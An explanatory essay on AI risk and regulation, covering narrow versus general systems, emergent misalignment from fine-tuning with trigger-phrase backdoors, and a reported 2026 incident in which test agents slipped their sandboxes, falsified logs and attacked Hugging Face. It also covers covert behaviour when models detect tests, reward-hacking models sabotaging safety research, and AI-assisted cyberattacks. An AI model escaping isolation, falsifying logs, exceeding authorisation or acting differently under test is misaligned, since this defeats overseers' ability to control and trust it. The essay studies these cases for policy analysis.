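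Drexler and Carlsmith disagree more about what people will want than about what is possible. Drexler says that combined services could reproduce the behaviour of a unified AGI, and that unintended agent-like behaviour needs further study. Carlsmith accepts that dividing the work makes oversight easier, because a person can perform one of the steps. But he expects competition to push people out as they become the slowest part of the process.

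Drexler expects much less of that pressure on the most important decisions. He grants that the need for speed can favour handing over tactical control in markets and battles, but argues that strategic decisions have higher stakes and depend less on speed, and that leaders can evaluate advice before acting on it. This argument is reasonable for decisions that take months, but weaker where many small tactical choices add up to a strategy, or where leaders approve advice they no longer have time to check.

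Carlsmith also lists commercial reasons to prefer general systems. People carry a phone even though a dedicated camera takes better pictures, and one assistant is easier to manage than separate ones for email, appointments and travel. He thinks specialisation may still reduce risk, since a system that is expert in cancer research but not in hacking or persuasion seems much less dangerous than one that is good at all three.

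Drexler's argument therefore establishes only that a collection of services need not be an agent. Whether a particular collection is one depends on how people connect the services and what they ask the whole system to do, so tests of the individual services cannot answer that question.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often make a specialised product by fine-tuning a general model on examples of one task. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that this can change a model's behaviour far outside the task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples did not discuss ethics, politics or AI.

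The researchers then asked open questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended harmful acts, and others said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect was weaker in an open model from Alibaba, at about 5%. The version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50%.

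The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Their controls suggest that fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained on secure code did not show it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user's request gave an innocent reason for it, such as a class on computer security. The difference therefore seems to lie in what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

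In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and rarely otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase could run thousands of tests and conclude that the model was safe.

Other groups soon found the effect with different training data. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it, at rates of up to 40%, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. It appeared even in a model with 500 million parameters. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of test cases. When Anthropic told the model in training that this cheating was acceptable, it still cheated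 but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, which is consistent with the computer-security control.

One explanation is that a general model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens an unpleasant one. Researchers at OpenAI found that a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters became stronger in misaligned models. Suppressing this pattern reduced the misalignment, and further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

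*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that the narrow and broad changes are closely linked. It describes the misalignment as broad but uneven, since some questions bring it out much more than others. The paper examines activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. A model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations in similar directions on the training prompts and the unrelated test questions.

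Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule for one narrow task, looking for a version of the model that learned the task just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They did not find a strong example, though one may exist. Soligo, Turner and colleagues confined the bad behaviour to medical questions by penalising changes in the model's other answers, but found that ordinary training favoured the broader change.

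Most harmless fine-tuning has no such effect, and the models in these experiments did not carry out any plan in the real world. The result also gives no evidence about a chess engine or a brain-scan detector trained from scratch. But it does show that training a model on a narrow task doesn't guarantee a narrow system. A coding assistant made from a general model keeps that model's other abilities, and the new training can change how it uses them.

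### Near-term AI as an existential risk factor

Specialised systems might also contribute to a catastrophe by weakening a society's ability to prevent one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how this could happen without AGI. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. That could mean extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dictatorship. An existential risk factor makes such an outcome more likely, or makes people less able to respond to it.

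Their routes differ greatly in how directly they lead from AI to the final danger:

| Use or effect of AI | What happens in between | Final danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious design of a pathogen | Someone still has to make and release it | Engineered pandemic |
| Energy used to train large models | Carbon emissions | Climate change |
| Surveillance | States gain power over their citizens | Stable repressive regime |
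| Competition between states over AI | An arms race takes attention from safety | Uncontrolled AGI |
| Competition between states over AI | Tension leads to a war between major powers | Nuclear or biological war |
| Social media feeds | Misinformation weakens public cooperation | Worse response to pandemics and climate change |
| Growing power of technology companies | Lobbying weakens political decisions | Worse response to dangers in general |

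Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's scheme includes cyberattacks only as something that worsens relations between states. They tentatively consider those relations the most important subject for research, because the relations affect five of the six dangers in their diagram. They call such comparisons "speculative at best", since counting connections does not measure their strength.

A system may cause harm directly and still pose only a small risk. By one estimate, training a language model released about 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly one part in 120 million of the world's annual emissions from fossil fuels. That estimate covered a long automated search for a network design, not a single ordinary training run. Models and their energy use have grown since then.

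An indirect route can matter more than a direct one. If rivalry over AI raised the chance of a major war in some period from 10% to 12%, those two percentage points would outweigh a direct cause with a chance of 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer none of their own. They make a good case that the indirect routes are possible, but one could draw similar diagrams for radio or aviation, so this doesn't show that AI's contribution is large.

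Several of these routes to harm also apply to general-purpose systems. States may compete hardest over general-purpose models, which can also write misinformation. Surveillance depends most clearly on specialised AI, because face recognition can strengthen a repressive government while working as intended.

### Which premises survive

The strongest premise is that a narrow system has few possible outputs. Having few outputs limited the damage the boat program could do. But a small range of outputs can include very dangerous ones, as the drug-design experiment showed, and people can connect a harmless-looking output to something powerful.

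The premise about testing holds for a system that works alone under stable, well-understood conditions. The imagined maze shows how a test can miss a misleading cue, and in the flash crash, other programs changed the conditions. Testing each part separately is also not enough for a system assembled from parts, like Carlsmith's automated executive.

A system trained only for a narrow task will usually have no model of its overseers, so it cannot plan to deceive them. None of the cases is a counterexample to this for a separate, purpose-built system. But Carlsmith's assembly could acquire a model of its overseers from its parts, and a fine-tuned general system may already have had one before fine-tuning.

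Many narrow systems don't seek power or try to preserve themselves, and in that sense the premise about aims is true of them. But lacking those aims gives no protection when the developer specifies the task badly or the user's own aim is harmful. A purpose-built narrow system is therefore unlikely to take control from people, but it can still help them cause a catastrophe.

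## Which risks did the expectation leave out, and how did the law change?

Unlike a narrow system, a general-purpose model can learn a lot about the people who oversee it. Developers train such models on text about computer networks, safety tests and AI companies, then connect them to tools that let them act. The experts of 2016 left out these systems, which fall short of AGI but have enough different skills to do things nobody built them to do.

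By late 2026 there was some evidence of four risks that the expectation left out: agents that exceed their authorisation, models with broad skill at cyberattacks, models that deceive the people testing them, and AI that speeds up AI research.

### The Hugging Face incident

An agent exceeds its authorisation when it does something the people responsible for it have not permitted. The best-documented case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its newest agents could break into software. OpenAI gave each agent its own virtual computer, or sandbox, and meant to cut it off from the other agents and the outside world. To pass, an agent had to exploit a planted flaw and submit a secret code as proof. OpenAI ran the tests without the usual safeguards against hacking, and it had not yet released one of the two models involved, according to Infobae.

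The agents found a way to contact one another. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026) reports that over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up work and falsified their own logs. In the end 688 of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* says OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. But Qubit reports that a security alarm had gone off on 27 June and that engineers let the tests continue.

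Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days on site and used the agents' messages and the written reasoning of about 1,300 agents. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring program worked, although news reports often describe the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the tasks. In all three accounts, the attack arose from the test itself.

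Qubit blames two human mistakes. Between 30% and 40% of the tasks were defective, and some were impossible to solve as intended because a file was missing or a necessary connection was blocked. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train the models never to give up, and rewarded them only for the secret code. An agent therefore earned nothing for reporting a broken task, but earned the full reward if it found a way round the rules.

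This is unusually good evidence, because the investigators could read what the agents wrote at the time. However, a model's written reasoning does not always show what caused its behaviour, and the investigators had considerable limits on their access and methods. OpenAI had also asked the agents to hack something. The incident shows that agents can exceed their authorisation on a large scale, but we can't estimate from it how often an agent that books travel or repairs software would do so.

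On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a different case, in which an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after its context (the information available to it for the task) was reset, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the behaviour was a side-effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but was not certain.

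People can also leave an agent's limits vague on purpose. Infobae describes an experiment, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which people could delegate a task to an AI by giving it a general goal, such as making more money. The share of people who acted honestly fell from 95% to as low as 12%. People could cheat this way without telling the AI to, and without the AI exceeding its instructions.

### Was it a loss of control?

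Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for several days, though it could still stop them once it understood what was happening. Whether OpenAI lost control does not depend on what its agents wanted. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues, which is a fair criticism of headlines that suggest a rebellion.

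In 2016, Stuart Russell argued that a distant danger could still deserve attention. In November 2026, he said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He added that they had so far occurred in cyberspace but could easily occur in financial markets.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces lectures by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training on human preferences and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, but lacked two main escalations: the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

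Much of the danger of a takeover would come from those two missing elements, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it first appears. Still, the agents broke into another company without either of them. The disagreement is about how easily further training could supply them. Christiano thinks that training models on scores makes them pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches the models to cheat more cleverly. In his personal judgement, the chance of a takeover is roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

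### Cyberattacks

Hackers have long used narrow tools, such as programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. A whole attack also requires reading technical documents, writing code, deciding which stolen files matter and perhaps composing a convincing email. A general-purpose model has some skill at all of these tasks, so one system can carry an attack through several stages that used to need different tools or people.

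In April 2026 Anthropic held back the public release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Infobae's account of the third AI100 report. This is strong evidence of breadth, since those programs are large, varied and heavily tested. But the evidence came from the company that built the model, and finding a flaw is only one part of a successful attack. The software's maintainers can also use such a model to find and repair flaws.

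An earlier case involved real victims. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but published too few technical details for outsiders to check this. It also found that Claude's output contained exaggerated results, such as supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

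In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio cites this case as a sign that language models' ability to help hackers has grown much faster than the ability to detect and block such use. He chairs the International AI Safety Report. Its 2026 edition, which draws on 100 experts, describes growing use of AI in real attacks.

### Models that behave differently in tests

The same edition warns that testing models before release is becoming harder because they increasingly detect when they are being studied. Bengio told Transformer that early signs of deception, cheating and this kind of awareness had provided some evidence for several previously theoretical worries.

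Suppose a model cheats on 10% of real tasks. It recognises 80% of tests as tests and never cheats on those, but treats the rest as real tasks. Testers would then observe a cheating rate of 2%. Running more tests would make their estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10%. By contrast, three thousand successful tests of a brain-scan detector are good evidence because the detector cannot distinguish a test scan from a patient's scan.

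OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published one of the more careful experiments in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In tests designed to elicit covert behaviour, the share of cases in which the model secretly broke the rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, its reasoning also included more remarks that it might be in a test. The researchers found that such remarks made covert behaviour less likely, so part of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

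These experiments use artificial situations, and a model can recognise a test without intending to deceive anyone. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face incident are in one respect better evidence, because OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking, not honesty. False logs can mislead the people responsible for noticing problems.

### AI research by AI

In 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports. Anthropic was concerned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might be closer than many people believe. In its essay on this concern, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic stated that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026.

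The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it contributes to research progress. Suppose programming takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of its former time, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, research would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. To speed research up much more, AI would also have to choose and interpret experiments, and laboratories would have to spend less time waiting for computers to run them.

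Companies' impressions of their own speed can also be wrong. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, though afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to want outsiders to measure companies' speed.

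AI has improved its own production in at least one clear case. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Gemini, had found faster code for a calculation used in training Gemini, cutting the training time by 1%. Christiano expects much larger effects within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research in the way he says it has already automated mathematics. The case for this risk is weaker than for the others because it depends on a forecast, but if the forecast is right, people would have less time to deal with the other risks.

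### The third AI100 report

The 2016 AI100 panel saw no imminent threat to humankind. The latest panel, a group of twelve chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among the report's main conclusions that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that few people had predicted where AI would be, even five years earlier.

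The outlook changed late. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study*, which announced the 2021 report, still drew attention to everyday applications and their abuse. That panel had also thought AI unlikely to develop common-sense reasoning, according to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*. SVVN quotes Wooldridge as saying that nobody foresaw the success of large language models. The report's wording, "few people", is more accurate, since OpenAI had publicly predicted in 2019 that larger models would improve at many tasks. In a November talk described in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge addressed why insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go.

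The reports of 2016 and 2026 contradict each other less directly than these phrases suggest. Emerging risks are not the same as an imminent threat to humankind, and the attack on Hugging Face damaged computer systems, not people. The reports differ more in their reasoning. The 2016 panel took reassurance from the absence of machines with self-sustaining long-term goals. In July 2026, people set a goal for the agents, which then pursued it for days across many computers. Whether or not that counts as self-sustaining, the agents were persistent enough to cause damage.

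The 2026 panel also kept the old harms on its list, writing that existing ethical concerns needed "ever more attention", and added new ones. Some of the new risks do not require an agent. Neither 2016 report considered a machine that could discuss a quarrel, but Infobae describes an experiment from the 2026 report in which people talked to a chatbot designed to agree with them. They became less willing to resolve their conflicts and more convinced they were right, and they preferred its answers.

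### AI as normal technology

The best-known case against treating general-purpose AI as a special danger is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to adopt those products. A laboratory can invent methods quickly while hospitals, courts and factories still need years to rearrange their work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them.

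Slow adoption also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control. A company is unlikely to put a system in charge of something important until it has proved reliable in less important work, so any bad behaviour should become apparent before the system has much power. They would rely on familiar safeguards, such as giving software only the access it needs, monitoring it, and installing fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. They doubt that developers can prevent misuse by building safeguards into the model, because a request for a marketing email may be identical to a request for a fraudulent one, and only the context distinguishes them. They would therefore put more effort into email filters and other defences outside the model.

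In a follow-up essay in September 2025, they explained that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable. That November, they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes automated research leading rapidly to superintelligence. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when strong AGI will arrive. They also agreed that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was unsolved.

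Some observations from 2026 favour Narayanan and Kapoor. Business use of agents was still in single-digit percentages, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. Constantin (2026) notes in *Stanford AI100 report* that the AI100 panel could not find AI's economic impact in national statistics or companies' returns. However, Infobae points out that another chapter of the same report treats American productivity in 2025 as an early sign of that impact. The Hugging Face incident also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of control quite well, since ordinary competence might have prevented the attack. OpenAI had set defective tasks, failed to isolate its agents and failed to act on an alarm.

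Other observations favour their opponents. The Decoder also reports that 53% of people already use generative AI, which is rapid uptake for a technology only a few years old. More importantly, the attack happened inside OpenAI, before any customer could have adopted one of the models. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against a system that its developer already runs on thousands of computers. The agents also got round their isolation and falsified their logs, defeating two familiar safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that OpenAI applied those safeguards badly. That is plausible for one incident, but it would become less convincing if similar failures continued after companies strengthened their controls.

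### Would the same policies serve both cases?

In 2016 the White House committee wrote that near-term policy should be "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears about superintelligent general AI were justified, which seemed to remove the need to settle such disputes. The committee thought the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on the longer term.

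The claim holds for low-cost measures. A measure is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. Suppose the loss is 10,000 units. Preventing it is worth 10 units to a sceptic who gives it a probability of 0.1%, and 1,000 units to a worried colleague who gives it 10%. Both would support a measure that costs 5 units, but only the colleague would support one that costs 500. This invented example shows why two people who agree about incident reports can still disagree about a pause.

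| Measure | If the risks are those of particular uses | If general systems may also escape control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better computer security and reports of incidents | Useful | Useful |
| Government experts who can test models | Useful | Useful |
| Accuracy rules for face recognition or hiring software | Useful | Little effect on agents |
| Audits of companies that build the largest models | Some use | Very useful |
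| Free release of trained models | Spreads benefits and improves defence | Prevents recall of a dangerous model |
| Limits on internal use, or a slower pace of development | Large cost for little benefit | Possibly essential |

Release policy is the hardest case for the White House claim, because the same action can be right on one view and wrong on the other. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting powerful models to a few companies, because this concentrates power and leaves society dependent on those companies' defences. Someone who expects a model to help design a pathogen or run an uncontrolled swarm of agents has reason to restrict it, because a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

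Despite its forecast, the committee recommended that the government watch for milestones that might show general AI was approaching. The researchers it consulted suggested success at broader and less structured tasks, the joining of different styles of AI, and progress on technical problems such as transfer. GPT-3 arguably met at least the first within four years. The policy included a way to notice that the forecast was failing, but it did not specify what the government should do next.

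American governments later wrote rules aimed at models. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September, California passed SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. In 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would require these developers to undergo regular independent audits of whether their precautions against catastrophe were adequate, not just whether they followed their own plans. The publication Transformer reports that the bill would also impose a three-year block on state laws about the development of AI models, and that its prospects were doubtful.

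### How the EU AI Act changed

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year after OpenAI published GPT-3, but the design still matched the 2016 expectation of narrow systems. It was a form of product-safety law, and most duties depended on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker supplied it for. The Commission listed high-risk purposes such as hiring, lending and policing. A company that sold software to rank job applicants would have to manage the software's risks, check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

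A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. If an employer adapted GPT-3 to rank applicants, the employer would have given the system its high-risk purpose and would owe most of the duties. But the employer could not examine the training data or correct a fault in the model. OpenAI could do both, yet it had not supplied the model for hiring. The same fault might affect thousands of other products built on the model.

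EU governments proposed rules for general-purpose systems in 2022, and the European Parliament added its own version in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models themselves. The final Act, which took effect in August 2024, kept the list of high-risk uses and added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Their makers must document the models, give information to companies that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

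The makers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For a standard language model a good approximation is

*C* = 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and four more when training adjusts it. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed about 3 × 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

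The main advantage of this test is that regulators can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do. It is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training, and a model can also improve by computing for longer when it answers. The Act partly allows for this. The Commission can include a model that falls below the threshold, and a company can argue that its model should be left out despite exceeding it.

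A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of them depends on what the maker says the model is for. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

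Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, the older part of the design, were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. Technical standards that companies needed to comply with the duties were not ready. Enforcement of Europe's rules for risks that the 2016 forecast left out therefore began more than a year ahead of enforcement of most rules for the harms that the forecast emphasised.

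Neither part fits the Hugging Face incident very well. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and its preamble excludes some models that a company uses only internally. The duties on systemic risk can cover a model's development if the company later sells the model, but a company could keep its most capable model for its own research.

Specialised scientific models can fall into another gap. The DNA model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula therefore gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European threshold. DNA design is also not on the list of high-risk uses. Biden's order had set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 would have exceeded about twentyfold.

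## Could AI development turn back to specialised systems?

The European and American laws on general-purpose models put duties on the companies that build them, but don't stop anyone from building them. Companies could still return to specialised systems if those were cheaper, or if companies and governments decided that generality was too dangerous.

### Making a small model from a large one

The argument from cost is mostly about small language models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, defines these as models that run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person's agent. As of 2025, the researchers considered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to be small.

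Developers often make small models by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Suppose a company wants a small model to sort customers' emails into refunds, deliveries and complaints. A human labeller would mark one email "refund" and move on. The large model might give "refund" a probability of 0.70, "delivery" 0.25 and "complaint" 0.05, because the customer wants money back for a late parcel. The developer then trains the student to lower

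*L* = −(0.70 ln *q*₁ + 0.25 ln *q*₂ + 0.05 ln *q*₃)

where *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are the student's own probabilities. A student that gives each answer one third has a loss of 1.10. The loss is lowest, at about 0.75, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so the student also learns that this email looks a little like a delivery question. A simpler method is to train the student on answers that the teacher has written. DeepSeek used its R1 model this way to produce students with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

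Fine-tuning a small model can take very little computing. One layer of such a model might multiply its input by a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million. A method called LoRA leaves that table unchanged and trains two smaller ones, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product it adds to the original. Together the smaller tables hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original. According to the Nvidia researchers, fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours of a graphics chip's time.

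### Why agents might use small models

The Nvidia researchers argue that agents use language models mostly for repetitive tasks. Developers write long instructions that restrict a general model to a few of its skills, and the surrounding software accepts answers in only one format. A small model trained on that format should make fewer formatting mistakes, and serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

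To convert an existing agent, a developer would first record its requests to the general model, along with the answers, and remove private information. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough. A program then groups similar requests to find the tasks that recur, and the developer fine-tunes a small model for each task. The general model's answers in effect label the training data, and labelling was the most expensive part of building a specialised system in 2016.

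For three open-source agents, the researchers estimated that a small model could reliably handle 60% of the language-model requests in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These figures are judgements based on what each agent does, and the researchers did not check them by replacing the models. Several of the small models and software products they recommend are Nvidia's own.

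Their evidence on ability is better but dated. For example, they cite an 8-billion-parameter Salesforce model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, at calling software tools. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends using small models by default and keeping large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and long documents.

### What routing saves

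An agent that uses both kinds of model needs a router, a program that sends each request to one of them. The router can be a small classifier that predicts whether the cheaper model can handle the request. In another design, the cheaper model answers first, and the router sends the request to the other model if the answer fails a check.

A small model can cost much less to use than a large one. In August 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output for GPT-5. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, cost one twenty-fifth as much, at $0.05 and $0.40. At those prices, which have since changed, a company handling a million requests a day, each with 800 tokens of input and 200 of output, would pay $3,000 a day for GPT-5 or $120 for GPT-5 nano.

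| Arrangement | Cost per day | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 handles everything | $3,000 | None |
| Nano handles 80% | $696 | 77% |
| Nano handles 80%, but GPT-5 has to redo a tenth of its answers | $936 | 69% |
| Nano handles 40%, the estimate for Open Operator | $1,848 | 38% |

Sending 80% of requests to nano saves the company about $840,000 a year. GPT-5 still accounts for $600 of the $696, so a cheaper small model would make little difference. The saving would be smaller if the hard requests were longer than the easy ones, as they often are.

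### What works against the savings

General models have become much cheaper. At GPT-4's launch prices in March 2023, the same million requests would have cost $36,000 a day, twelve times as much as with the far more capable GPT-5. If prices fell twelvefold again, the bill would be $250 a day, or about $91,000 a year. A small model that handled every request and cost nothing to run could then save at most that much, which might not pay for one engineer to build and maintain it. However, companies tend to send more requests when models are cheaper, and models that reason at length use more tokens per request, so total spending may fall more slowly than prices.

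A company that runs its own small models may also leave expensive chips idle. Suppose a small model needs a tenth of the computing power a general model needs per request, but its chips are busy only 10% of the time. If the general model is shared by thousands of customers and keeps its chips busy 80% of the time, the small model costs four-fifths as much per request, instead of a tenth. The Nvidia researchers accept this objection as valid and say the answer depends on the case, though they expect better scheduling software to help. Companies can also avoid the problem by renting a shared small model, as in the GPT-5 nano example.

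Somebody also has to test, update and connect the separate models. Carlsmith's point that one assistant is easier to manage than several matters most to small businesses. With 10,000 requests a day instead of a million, the saving in the example is only $8,400 a year.

Even if small models prevail, they will not be narrow in the 2016 sense. GPT-5 nano can translate, summarise and write code. A small model fine-tuned to sort emails usually keeps some of its other abilities. Distillation also needs a capable teacher model, so companies that want better small models have a reason to keep paying for larger general ones.

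### Tool AI

Proposals for deliberately turning back to specialised systems differ in what they would give up. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about superintelligence, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which uses Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can ignore that route, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into following its advice.

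According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, and that AGI would probably work as a tool by default.

His tool could therefore be completely general, as long as it didn't act. Some people objected that a tool would need to act to gather data. He answered that it could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend collecting more. Others told him that developers racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that such developers would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

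Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he argued that a tool AI would be hard to build and was not obviously how AGI would or should be developed. *Tools want to become agents* adds the objection that the AI is itself one of its owner's most useful resources, so the best plan for reaching a goal may be to let the AI carry it out. If a tool openly recommended this, a person would still make the decision but would have a strong reason to agree.

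Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in 2016 that he had once thought the distinction between tool AI and agent AI might explain why experts were unconcerned about AI, but that he had changed his mind.

### Aguirre's limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would restrict a combination of properties. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI by high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that the worst dangers arise when one system has all three. He counts a self-driving car as strong only in autonomy, GPT-4 only in generality and AlphaFold only in intelligence. These are the rules he proposes for each combination, where a safety case is a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low:

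| System | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak in all three | None | None |
| Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
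| Above either computing limit | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the limit |

The computing limits are 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. The training limit is a hundred times the European threshold for "systemic risk", and in March 2025 Aguirre thought no existing model had reached the training limit. A cluster performing 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 116 days to reach it. The training total for a distilled model includes the operations used to train its teacher, so a company could not avoid the limit by training a huge model and releasing only a small one distilled from it.

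Aguirre also wants developers of systems strong in all three properties to face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody could show they were careless. In the worst cases, executives could face criminal penalties. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, that it used less than a tenth of the permitted computing power, or that it was guaranteed safe. Aguirre expects the threat of liability and prosecution to deter companies from building AGI before regulators have caught up.

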